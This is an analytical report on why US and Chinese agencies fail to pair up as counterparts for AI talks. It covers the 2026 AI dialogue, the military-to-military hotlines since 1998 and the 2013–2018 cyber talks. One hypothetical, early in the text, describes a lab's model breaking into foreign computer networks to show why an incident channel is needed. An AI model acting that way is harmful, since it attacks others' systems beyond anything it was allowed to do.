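# Which US and Chinese agencies would negotiate and carry out AI agreements, and why they do not match

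## What a counterpart agency is, and the main bodies on each side

The United States and China are rivals in artificial intelligence (AI), but since 2024 their governments have tried intermittently to discuss its dangers. Officials first met in Geneva in May 2024, then did not meet on the subject again for two years. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and Beijing calls the AI Dialogue. By September, they had also agreed to plan a line for warning each other of trouble, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

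The US and Chinese governments divide the work of negotiating and carrying out AI agreements differently. A counterpart is the body or person on the other side with the matching job and enough standing to deal with. An American official looking for one in Beijing often finds an agency or official with a different job, a lower or higher rank, or no power over the people who would have to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the 2026 dialogue, argues that this is one reason goodwill between leaders can open a channel without producing lasting cooperation. It also treats mistrust and strategic competition as fundamental, so badly matched agencies are at most part of the explanation.

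### Agreeing a promise and carrying it out

On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Treasury does not command troops, so if the promise is to change anything, the Pentagon and China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) will have to turn it into orders. They would first need to know what it covers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". A rule for any decision would apply to an officer choosing a target from a list drawn up by software, while a rule for major actions might apply only to the people who launch a campaign.

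A negotiating body agrees the text of an agreement, and an implementing body carries it out. Sometimes one institution does both, as when two central banks sign a currency swap agreement and then carry out the swap themselves. In AI the two bodies are usually different, and the implementing body has the harder job. It needs a mandate, meaning the powers that a law, a decree or a Party decision gives it. It also needs people who understand the technology and quick access to the top leaders on sensitive matters.

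The incident channel shows why. Suppose a model at a private laboratory starts breaking into computer networks abroad. The government can learn of this only if the company reports it, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Specialists must then judge whether the event is serious or a false alarm. Then an official must decide, perhaps within hours, whether to tell a rival government about a failure at home, and few officials would do so without approval from above. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the two governments' public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

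In both governments, the people with the necessary knowledge and the people with the necessary power mostly work in different offices. Asia Society calls this the expertise–authority gap. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model-testing body in the US Commerce Department, has more expertise in evaluating advanced models than any other part of the government, but it works through voluntary agreements with the companies and cannot stop them from releasing a model.

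Some analysts would ask less of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two governments to regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing their risks, without making either government's actions depend on the other's promises. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, likewise expects the most important steps to be domestic ones for now. If they are right, a delegation needs experts more than it needs people who can bind a ministry, and the mismatch between agencies matters much less. Their view suits the sharing of test methods, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) listed among the dialogue's tasks. It suits the incident channel and the military pledge less well. Even a promise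 that each government makes for its own reasons has little effect until particular people carry it out.

### Four kinds of mismatch

A counterpart mismatch is a difference in function, rank, authority or purpose between the bodies that two governments send to the same talks. These four categories are a working classification that neither government uses.

- Function: one government has no body with the other's job. CAISI is a government agency that tests models, while the nearest Chinese body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is, as Asia Society points out, a network of existing institutions that does no testing of its own.
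- Rank: both governments have a body for the job, but the two differ in standing. The US defense secretary reports directly to the president, whereas China's defence minister had in 2024 only the grade of a regional theatre commander, according to Defense One's *Did China just demote its defense ministry?* (2024).
- Authority: the negotiators cannot bind those who must act. Diplomats from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) can accept a text on model testing, but they cannot direct the regulators, the industry ministry or the army.
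- Purpose: each government sends a different kind of official because it sees the meeting differently. At Geneva, by MacCarthy and Schonander's account, the Americans brought a team of technical experts and met a Chinese delegation that included political and foreign-policy officials.

These faults need different repairs. A government can correct a difference in rank by sending somebody more senior. If its negotiators lack authority, it can add the implementing agencies to the delegation, with one lead agency speaking for them all. A missing function takes longer to fix, because the government has to build an institution or give an existing one a new mandate. Fixing one fault can also create another problem. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander passed on a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven men at the top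 of the Communist Party. Cai would have brought authority, but they worried that his presence would make the first meeting political rather than technical. Sheehan sees the same tension throughout the Chinese system, where the people best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power, and those who hold power often lack the experience or the wish to deal with foreigners.

Some mismatches are deliberate. Each government chooses whom it sends, and one that wants to concede little has a reason to send people who can promise little. Defense One raised the possibility that the Chinese defence minister's weak position may have signalled that military contacts with Washington were a low priority for Beijing. In such cases, the mismatch results from reluctance, which sending a more influential official would not change.

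### How each government directs its agencies

China has a Communist Party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, and at every level the Party leader outranks the government leader, according to Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). The government administers what the Party decides. Ministries belong to the State Council, China's cabinet, but in each important field a central commission, a Party body of senior leaders, directs their work. Lawrence's 2024 edition of *China Primer* notes that Xi upgraded some of these commissions from "leading small groups". Grünberg's *The CCP's nerve center* regards the commissions and the remaining groups as the core of the political system. The Party also keeps its own committees inside state institutions and, according to Congressional Research Service's *China's Political System in Charts*, requires those institutions to report to higher Party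 bodies. In AI, senior Party bodies usually give direction and approval while ministries and regulators write the rules. In June 2025 the Politburo, the Party's leading group of about two dozen officials, told the commissions to plan, discuss and oversee major tasks without taking over the functions of others, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025). The warning suggests that some had been doing so. This is hard for outsiders to check because the Party has never published an official list of these bodies, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations*. Because commissions direct ministries, a minister negotiating with a foreign government may need the consent of a commission that has sent nobody to the talks.

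In the United States, the president directs the departments, with no ruling party above them. To settle questions that involve several departments, the president uses the National Security Council (NSC), which Congress created in 1947. The president chairs the council. By law its members include the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury, and the president may invite others, such as the commerce secretary. Most of the work happens below the council, in what Americans call the interagency process. White House staff under the national security adviser gather officials from the departments concerned and try to agree on a common position. Whatever these officials cannot settle goes to their deputy secretaries, then to the secretaries, and finally to the president. The NSC staff can broker a position and lead a delegation, as one of its senior directors did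 at Geneva, but it cannot regulate a company or command a military unit, because each department acts under its own statutes. The president can also choose someone outside the NSC staff to lead. Bessent leads the American side in 2026 because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had already assigned to him, although, as Asia Society notes, the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and Bessent has a small staff for this work.

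A central commission and the NSC both stand between a leader and the ministries, but they are only loosely alike. A commission has the backing of the Party's own chain of command, and its permanent office can be inside the agency it directs. The NSC staff get all their authority from the president, and many of them leave when the president does.

### Why the main bodies do not pair off

Seven bodies come up repeatedly in talks on AI, three of them American and four Chinese.

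| Body | Main work | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| State Department (US) | Conducts diplomacy and negotiates agreements | The president |
| Pentagon, or Defense Department (US) | Runs the armed forces | The president, as commander-in-chief |
| Commerce Department (US) | Supports industry, sets measurement standards, controls exports | The president |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs, MFA (China) | Conducts diplomacy and represents China in AI talks | The State Council and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
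| People's Liberation Army, PLA (China) | Serves as the Party's armed forces | The Central Military Commission |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, MIIT (China) | Makes industrial policy and technical standards | The State Council |
| Cyberspace Administration of China, CAC (China) | Regulates online content, data and AI services | The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission |

The State Department and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) are the closest pair. Both handle foreign relations, and both have an arms-control section with a claim to a role in AI. The head of the Chinese section also holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. But the offices they send to talks may not match. At the Geneva meeting, the State Department sent its envoy for critical and emerging technology. The MFA put its department for North America and Oceania in charge, as Geopolitechs' *China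 Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points out, and so treated the meeting more as part of relations with the United States than as a technical negotiation. The MFA has little capacity of its own to assess what an advanced model can do, so it also relies on outside specialists, including Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

The military pair is a much worse match, though it looks just as natural. The Strategist's *How China commands its ‘people’s army’* describes the PLA as "a branch of the party, not the Chinese state". The PLA takes its orders from the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi chairs. The American chain of command runs from the president through the defense secretary to the commanders in the field, but China's defence minister is not in the equivalent chain. According to South China Morning Post's *Why the role of Chinese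 defence minister isn’t exactly what it sounds*, he is mainly a public representative. His ministry deals with foreign armies, the press and the local governments that find recruits.

Earlier ministers could make up for this with a seat on the CMC, which gave them direct access to Xi. In July 2024 a meeting of the Party's Central Committee did not give one to Admiral Dong Jun, then the minister. A Chinese officer's standing depends on more than personal promotion, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Reassessment of the CMC Member grade in the PLA* describes how the PLA also gives every organisation a grade. Defense One, writing when the CMC had two vice chairmen, suggested that the Pentagon might prefer to deal with one of them, as it had some years before. By October 2026 Xi's purges had left one general on the commission, Zhang Shengmin. He also has a post overseeing discipline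 inside the armed forces, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). An American defense secretary who wants a counterpart with command authority would now have to deal with either Zhang or Xi.

The US Department of Commerce does work that China divides among several bodies, so China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) is only a partial counterpart. MOFCOM handles export controls. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and many technical standards, while a standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) deals with AI safety. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), a powerful economic planning agency, handles large plans and investment, and can overrule MOFCOM when a case involves strategic technology. An American commerce official who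 wanted to discuss both chip exports and model testing would therefore need to meet at least two Chinese delegations, and the agency with final authority might still be absent.

The CAC has no American equivalent. It polices what people may read and publish online, and it has written and enforced most of China's binding rules on AI, including compulsory registration and testing of models before release. It also serves as the office of a Party commission, now under Cai Qi, and its director is a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. The First Amendment would prevent Congress from giving a US agency the CAC's power to control speech. CAISI, which tests models, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend networks, could together do some of the CAC's other work, but neither can order a company to hold a model back. Sheehan thinks the CAC would suit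 a working group on testing but would be unlikely to lead a delegation. It focuses on domestic matters, its main concern has been political content, and as far as Sheehan knows it has little experience of discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

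## The Pentagon and the Chinese military, 1998 to 2026

American and Chinese officers have had formal contacts since 1979, but each government has cut them off during disputes. Washington did so after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of June 1989. Some contacts resumed in 1993 but never regained their earlier depth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021). The channels in use today date from 1998 or later, and most exist to keep a collision or near miss from turning into a fight.

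### Who sits at each end

| Channel | Began | American end | Chinese end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | 1998 | Indo-Pacific Command | PLA Navy |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | 2006 | Pentagon policy office | CMC Office for International Military Cooperation |
| Defense Telephone Link | 2008 | Pentagon | Ministry of National Defense |
| Memoranda on notifications and encounters | 2014 | Pentagon | Ministry of National Defense |
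| Joint Staff Dialogue Mechanism | 2017 | Joint Staff | CMC Joint Staff Department |
| Crisis Communications Working Group | 2020 | Pentagon policy office | CMC Office for International Military Cooperation |

US defence secretary William Cohen and Chinese defence minister General Chi Haotian signed the maritime agreement in January 1998. Chi was a closer match for an American defence secretary than recent Chinese ministers have been, because he was also a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. His successor, Cao Gangchuan, held both posts too. From 2008 the minister was only an ordinary member of the commission, and Dong Jun, who became minister in December 2023, had no seat on it. The American post did not change in those years, so the gap in rank results largely from Chinese decisions.

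The 2008 telephone link connects the Pentagon to China's defense ministry, whose head commands no troops. In 2015 the two militaries agreed on an annex meant to make using the link in a crisis more routine. The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers still think China is reluctant to use the link or commit to procedures for using it.

The closest precedent for a promise about AI is the pair of memoranda from 2014, because the officials who signed them were not the people who had to change their behaviour. One encourages each military to tell the other about major exercises and changes of policy, and the other sets rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Both are voluntary. Officials in both countries have called the rules on encounters effective, but the Pentagon publicised at least nine incidents between American and Chinese aircraft over the South China Sea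 from March to May 2020 alone. It is unclear whether the ministry's commitment failed to reach the pilots or whether their commanders wanted to keep up the pressure.

The 2017 mechanism came closest to pairing bodies that do the same job. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed it in Beijing that August with General Fang Fenghui, chief of the Joint Staff Department of China's Central Military Commission (CMC). Both men's staffs turn political decisions into plans and orders, which a military agreement requires. Beijing replaced Fang within two weeks of the signing, but the two staffs still held a first meeting in Washington that November. In 2019 a military court sentenced Fang to life in prison for corruption.

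Doshi (2020) concluded that three decades of effort had produced mechanisms of little use, and noted that the two governments rarely used crisis lines even in crises. His examples include the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American EP-3 surveillance plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Both happened before the defence telephone link existed, so they are better evidence of Chinese habits in a crisis than of how well that line works. His comparison with the Soviet Union is stronger evidence. In 1989 the American and Soviet chiefs of staff signed an agreement on preventing dangerous military activities, which operated at the level of commands. Doshi found no comparable effort between the United States and China.

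### The argument over whom Austin could call

Lloyd Austin became defense secretary in January 2021. By May, according to press reports, he had tried and failed three times to arrange talks with General Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the CMC. Beijing wanted him to speak to the defense minister, General Wei Fenghe, instead.

Austin wanted to deal with Xu because Xu had more influence than Wei, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSLS (2022). Xu helped Xi direct the whole PLA, which made him the nearest Chinese equivalent to a defense secretary. Wei was also a member of the commission but ranked below Xu.

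Beijing argued that protocol has ministers deal with ministers. A Chinese military source told Chan, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, that the American request rested on a misunderstanding, and Chinese media accused Austin of disregarding diplomatic protocol. The objection had some merit, because Xu was also a member of the Politburo, a level above ordinary ministers, so in Beijing's view the Americans were asking to deal one level up. The Los Angeles Times (2022) reported that Austin's predecessors had typically spoken with Wei, most recently in August 2020.

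The Carnegie Endowment (2021) found the refusal surprising, since James Mattis, an earlier defense secretary, had met Xu only three years before. 

That precedent carries less weight for a telephone call. Mattis was visiting Beijing, where he also met Wei and Xi, and a host can have a senior official receive a visitor without accepting that official as the visitor's regular counterpart. Beijing did the same in August 2024 for Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who met Zhang Youxia, by then the senior vice-chairman.

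Austin accepted Beijing's choice of counterpart and spoke to Wei over the 2008 link on 20 April 2022, ending what Wang, in the South China Morning Post, described as protracted wrangling over protocol. The war in Ukraine had given Washington a new reason to want the conversation, but the call did follow the American concession. Rank explains this interruption better than any other since 1998.

### Three refusals in 2022 and 2023

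On 5 August 2022, two days after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, left Taiwan, China's Foreign Ministry cancelled the talks between theatre commanders, the defence policy talks and the maritime meetings. Participants ranged from working-level naval officers to the commanders of whole regions, so a dispute about rank could not have stopped all these channels at once. The Foreign Ministry has no authority over the PLA, which suggests that the leadership above both made the decision. Austin and Wei still met in Cambodia that November, a week after Biden and Xi held a summit in Bali.

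On 4 February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Austin immediately asked to speak to Wei, and Beijing again refused. China's defence ministry later said that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Protocol was not the obstacle, because Wei was the person Beijing had told Austin to ask for. Wei's limited authority may have mattered a little, since he could hardly have explained the balloon without instructions and was safer not answering until he had them. But China's leaders could have given him instructions within hours if they had wanted the conversation.

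Austin proposed a meeting with Li Shangfu, Wei's successor, at the June 2023 Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore. Li had been under American sanctions since 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, which he had overseen as head of the PLA's Equipment Development Department. Beijing refused the meeting, and the two men only shook hands at dinner. The Pentagon maintained that the sanctions did not prevent Li from holding official talks. Fortune (2023) reported that China blamed sanctions for its refusal to restart military communications. Li held the same rank as Wei had, so rank does not explain the refusal. Xi's choice of a man under American sanctions to meet foreign defence chiefs was political, as was Washington's decision to leave the sanctions in place.

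That October, shortly before a Chinese security forum opened, defence ministry spokesman Wu Qian said that the ranks of participants in exchanges were "not the most important" and that the contents mattered more. Two years earlier, Beijing had turned Austin away because of rank. Beijing does seem to care about protocol, but it also invokes it selectively.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* describes how the PLA suspended exchanges in October 2008 and used the suspension to demand an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, to legal limits on contacts and to the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. Beijing limited contacts again in 2018 after another arms sale and the sanctions on Li's department. American officials mostly regard the channels as a safety measure that ought to work best when relations are worst, while Chinese leaders have often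 treated them as a benefit to withdraw at such times. PLA officers also worry that openness favours the stronger military by showing the Americans where China is weak.

Washington has withheld contacts too. In 2018 Mattis withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise, citing Chinese militarisation of the South China Sea. Some American analysts want every exchange to depend on what China gives in return.

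### Contacts resume while the commission empties

Biden and Xi agreed to restore the channels when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, had failed to secure this in Beijing in June, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). Xi's dismissal of Li in October removed the dispute over sanctions, but the leaders' wish for a successful summit was probably the larger cause of the agreement, since the theatre commanders' talks and maritime meetings had never depended on Li.

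The calls then resumed in stages. In December 2023 General Charles Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke to General Liu Zhenli, who ran the CMC's Joint Staff Department. The two defence chiefs held a call in April 2024, as Robertson (2024) reported in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*. On 31 May Austin and Dong met in Singapore for over an hour, the first substantive in-person talks between the two countries' defence chiefs in 18 months, according to Teng and Abbugao (2024). Austin said afterwards that calls between commanders would resume in the coming months, and he welcomed plans for a crisis communications group by the end of the year. Pentagon officials also reported fewer dangerous interceptions of American aircraft after the summit. If they were right, Chinese pilots were following Xi's wishes without any new document.

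The improvement lasted about a year. In November 2024 Dong declined to meet Austin in Laos (Robertson 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Dong had already met Austin once that year without a seat on the CMC, so his lack of one cannot explain the refusal.

Under the second Trump administration, military contacts have followed those between the leaders just as closely. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, spoke to Dong by video in September 2025 and met him in Kuala Lumpur at the end of October, just after Trump and Xi had met in South Korea. Hegseth then announced that he and Dong had agreed to set up military channels to calm any problems, although several such channels already existed on paper. In May 2026 he travelled to Beijing with Trump, which Pearls and Irritations' *What does Pentagon chief Hegseth’s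 presence in China say* noted was rare for a defense secretary.

After the September 2026 summit in Washington, the two governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. The Chinese text, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw such steps as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". By mid-November the two militaries were still negotiating. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting, attributes the slow pace to disagreements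 inside the US administration. If that is right, this delay came from Washington rather than from China's divided military bureaucracy.

The working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, held talks with Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of the Americas and Oceania bureau in the CMC's Office for International Military Cooperation, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). They are a reasonable match in rank and function, since both manage relations with the other military. The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but Xinhua's *国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026) counts the November session as only the fourth. The group first met in October 2020, by teleconference, according to The Star's *China-US tension* (2020).

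As these meetings multiplied, Xi was removing the people who could give orders. The Party expelled He Weidong, a CMC vice-chairman, in October 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, whom Sullivan had met, and Liu Zhenli, whom Brown had phoned. Trump had already dismissed Brown in February 2025. Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the commission, rose through political work and has not led a theatre command.

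The purges have damaged senior relationships more than routine contacts. The crisis group and the maritime talks continued because liaison officers and naval staff run them, and Li's fall in 2023 even removed an obstacle. But any American who had built a relationship with Zhang Youxia or Liu Zhenli lost it when the general was purged. Their replacements know what happened to them, and we can infer that they will probably be slow to tell a foreigner anything Xi has not approved. That matters for a crisis line, whose value depends on somebody answering before the leader has had time to decide.

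### Turning a promise about AI into orders

Bessent's Treasury announced the November 2026 promise on military AI but has no part in any of these channels. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The leaders had agreed on wording before their militaries agreed on procedures, as happened with the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

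The American side would naturally start with the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in January 2023, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The office of the under secretary for policy, which is responsible for the directive, would have to decide whether the presidents' promise requires anything more, such as human approval of software that recommends targets but does not fire weapons. The Joint Staff would then have to put the answer into standing rules of engagement, and the regional commands would have to put it into their own plans and training.

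In China, the CMC would have to issue the order. The Joint Staff Department is the natural body to draft rules for operations, and the Equipment Development Department is the natural body to write them into the requirements for new weapons, with advice from the PLA's AI bodies. The theatre commands would apply the rules.

As far as public accounts show, no official channel has yet brought these offices together to discuss AI. Carras works in the policy office responsible for the American directive, so she can easily reach its drafters. Wang Wei's office handles foreign relations and would have to take questions to other parts of the CMC. The 2017 mechanism connected the right staffs, but for crisis communication. The maritime talks include officers who run operations. These talks took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, including the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The agenda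 in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) covers encounters at sea and in the air and has no item on AI. The September summit text also treats AI and military matters separately, with the AI dialogue and incident channel among its eight numbered outcomes and the military memorandum in a closing paragraph.

American law would complicate a meeting of the right people. Since 1999 Congress has barred the defense secretary from authorising contacts that create a security risk by exposing the PLA to any of twelve areas of American military activity, including nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, and advanced joint combat operations. Exchanging the text of a rule on human approval should be safe, especially as the Pentagon's directive is public. But a Chinese officer would need to know how an American headquarters applies the rule in order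 to believe it, and explaining that comes much closer to what the law prohibits.

The most sustained discussion of military AI between the two countries has been unofficial. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* introduces proposals by members of both delegations. Such talks can develop ideas that officials later use, but the participants cannot bind either military. According to Brookings, the experts concluded that they needed parallel American and Chinese glossaries of AI terms to be sure what the other team meant. An exchange of draft orders would face the same problem from the start.

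## The cyber talks of 2013 to 2018, where the counterparts were changed

It is hard to tell from the military channels whether better-matched agencies help, because the two governments mostly kept the same offices in charge as relations improved and worsened. Their talks on hacking come closer to a test, because the agencies changed while the main dispute stayed the same. Diplomats led the talks from 2013, and police and security ministers took over most of the work in 2015. Throughout, Washington accused Chinese state hackers of stealing trade secrets from American companies to benefit Chinese ones.

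### Diplomats in the lead, 2013 and 2014

The two governments set up a Cyber Working Group in April 2013, and it first met in Washington on 8 July. Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, had Dai Bing of the MFA as his counterpart, according to the BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets*. The meeting's official purpose was to exchange views on international law and norms in cyberspace, raise concerns and develop ways to cooperate.

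China Business Review's *The first US-China cybersecurity working group meets next week* traced the US push for the talks to Chinese state actors' theft of corporate secrets, as distinct from routine political and military spying. In February 2013, the security firm Mandiant had attributed years of such theft to the PLA's Unit 61398. At China's insistence, the talks dealt with commercial theft separately from military operations and espionage. This was awkward because the United States was accusing Chinese soldiers of stealing commercial secrets.

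Washington Free Beacon's *U.S., China Talk Cyber Theft at Strategic Dialogue* (2013) reports that Eric Rosenbach, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, joined Painter and that the Chinese team also included military officials. The group was part of a larger Strategic Security Dialogue, and Lieutenant General Wang Guanzhong, a deputy chief of the PLA's General Staff, attended that dialogue's session the next day. Unit 61398 was part of the General Staff, so Wang was about as close to the hackers' chain of command as any official American diplomats were likely to meet.

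On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398 with stealing secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. It had never indicted hackers working for a state, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers*. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Qin Gang accused Washington of a "lack of sincerity" and announced that China was suspending the cyber working group, according to Xinhua's *China suspends cyber working group activities with US* (2014). China's defence ministry issued its own denial. American officials hoped to revive the group when Secretary of State John Kerry visited Beijing that July, but they made no progress, according to FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry’s Beijing trip* (2014).

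The MFA could not have ordered the PLA to stop hacking. At most, its diplomats could have carried the complaint to leaders with power over both. But Wang's presence gave the Americans a more direct route to the PLA, and that did not produce a promise either, because Xi had not decided to make one. Chinese officials denied the theft in public. Arms Control Today's *US, China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013) reports that James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Congress in July 2013 that they had stopped denying it in private. A more powerful delegation would probably have had the same instructions to deny everything. The choice of diplomats does not explain why the group collapsed either, since Beijing would have had reason to walk out on almost any American official in the week when Washington charged five PLA officers.

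### Meng Jianzhu's visit and the accord of September 2015

In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed his administration to freeze the assets of people and companies behind serious cyber attacks or profiting from stolen secrets. By the end of August, weeks before Xi's first state visit to Washington, newspapers were reporting that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese targets. Xi then sent Meng Jianzhu to Washington, which *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations study by Segal and Laskai, treats as a response to the threat of sanctions.

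Meng sat on the Politburo and ran the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the Party body that directs the police, the courts and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. He spent 9 to 12 September in Washington as Xi's special envoy, hosted by the secretary of homeland security, Jeh Johnson. The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015) also lists talks with the FBI director, the national security adviser and officials from the State, Treasury and Justice departments and the intelligence agencies.

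The visit gave American law enforcement a counterpart who directed Chinese law enforcement and was senior enough to speak to Xi. But Meng's commission had no more authority over the PLA than the MFA did. He could make promises about military hackers only because Xi had sent him, so a diplomat with the same instructions might have reached the same deal.

Obama and Xi announced the accord on 25 September. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) gives the terms below but names agencies only for the ministerial dialogue. For the other terms, the agencies listed are those that later did the work or, for theft, those that were in a position to commit it.

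| Commitment | American bodies that had to act | Chinese bodies that had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Answer requests for help with malicious cyber activity promptly, investigate, and report progress | Justice Department, FBI, Homeland Security | Ministry of Public Security (MPS), with other civilian agencies |
| Refrain from stealing business secrets, or knowingly supporting such theft, to give companies an advantage | Intelligence agencies and the military | PLA, MSS and their contractors |
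| Review the handling of requests twice a year, with a hotline for cases that get stuck | Attorney general and homeland security secretary | One official of ministerial rank, with the MPS, the MSS, the Ministry of Justice and the internet regulator (CAC) |
| Discuss norms of state behaviour in a senior experts' group | State Department | MFA |

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same terms in nearly the same words in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), so the later arguments over compliance were about a shared set of terms.

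The promise on theft left a lot of room for interpretation because it depended on intent. A hacker who copies navigation software from an aerospace company may be working for an air force or for a rival manufacturer. Segal and Laskai note that the pledge might not cover attacks on defence contractors or on makers of technology with both civilian and military uses. The accord also gave nobody the job of checking compliance. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch*, Lynch and Johnson presented the ministerial dialogue as a way to make sure that both governments kept their commitments, but the accord only tasked it with reviewing how quickly and how well each government answered the other's requests.

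### How the ministerial dialogue worked

Lynch and Johnson held the first round in Washington on 1 December 2015 with Guo Shengkun, a state councillor who was also minister of public security. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), the Chinese delegation drew on seven bodies, including Meng's commission, the MSS, the MFA and MIIT. Neither the PLA nor the Pentagon as such was listed, although the American "Intelligence Community" includes several Pentagon agencies.

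The ministers agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how soon an answer was due. If FBI agents traced a break-in at an American company to a server in Shanghai, they could send the MPS the details and ask for the server's records, and the MPS would investigate and report its progress. If the MPS did not do so, a minister or vice-minister could raise the case on the hotline, which Chen (2015) described in *Key consensus reached on cybercrimes* as a line for important and urgent cases. At their next meeting, the ministers would review how requests had been handled.

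This works well enough for a criminal gang, whose arrest both police forces would welcome, but much less well for hackers employed by a government. Chinese police have no power to search an army barracks. If the records led to one, the MPS would have had to ask the Party leadership what to tell the Americans, which would have put it in the same position as the MFA two years earlier.

The second round was in Beijing in June 2016. Guo's American co-chair was Suzanne Spaulding, an under secretary of homeland security two levels below Johnson, according to The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016). Beijing went ahead despite her lower rank, though five years later it turned Lloyd Austin away on grounds of protocol. The officials settled how the hotline would work and planned to test it before September. They had held a joint tabletop exercise in April and now agreed to exchange samples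 of malicious software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016).

By the third round, in Washington on 7 December 2016, the hotline was running. It had taken between nine and fourteen months to open, even though the ministries were well matched and had an agreed purpose. That is a useful comparison for judging progress on the AI incident channel of September 2026. The two governments were also keeping a joint status report on their cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). The ministers repeated the pledge on theft and recommended that the dialogue meet once a year, although the presidents had promised two meetings a year.

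None of the three summaries gives the number of requests that either government sent, answered or ignored, so outsiders can tell that the machinery existed but not how much it did. The Americans were not fully satisfied, or at least wanted to keep up the pressure. After the third round, Susan Rice, the national security adviser, met Guo to stress the importance of "fully adhering" to the commitments, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (2016).

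In April 2017 Trump and Xi set up a Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue as one of four new channels between their governments. Cyber issues thus stayed with law enforcement under the new US administration.

### The diplomats' group on norms

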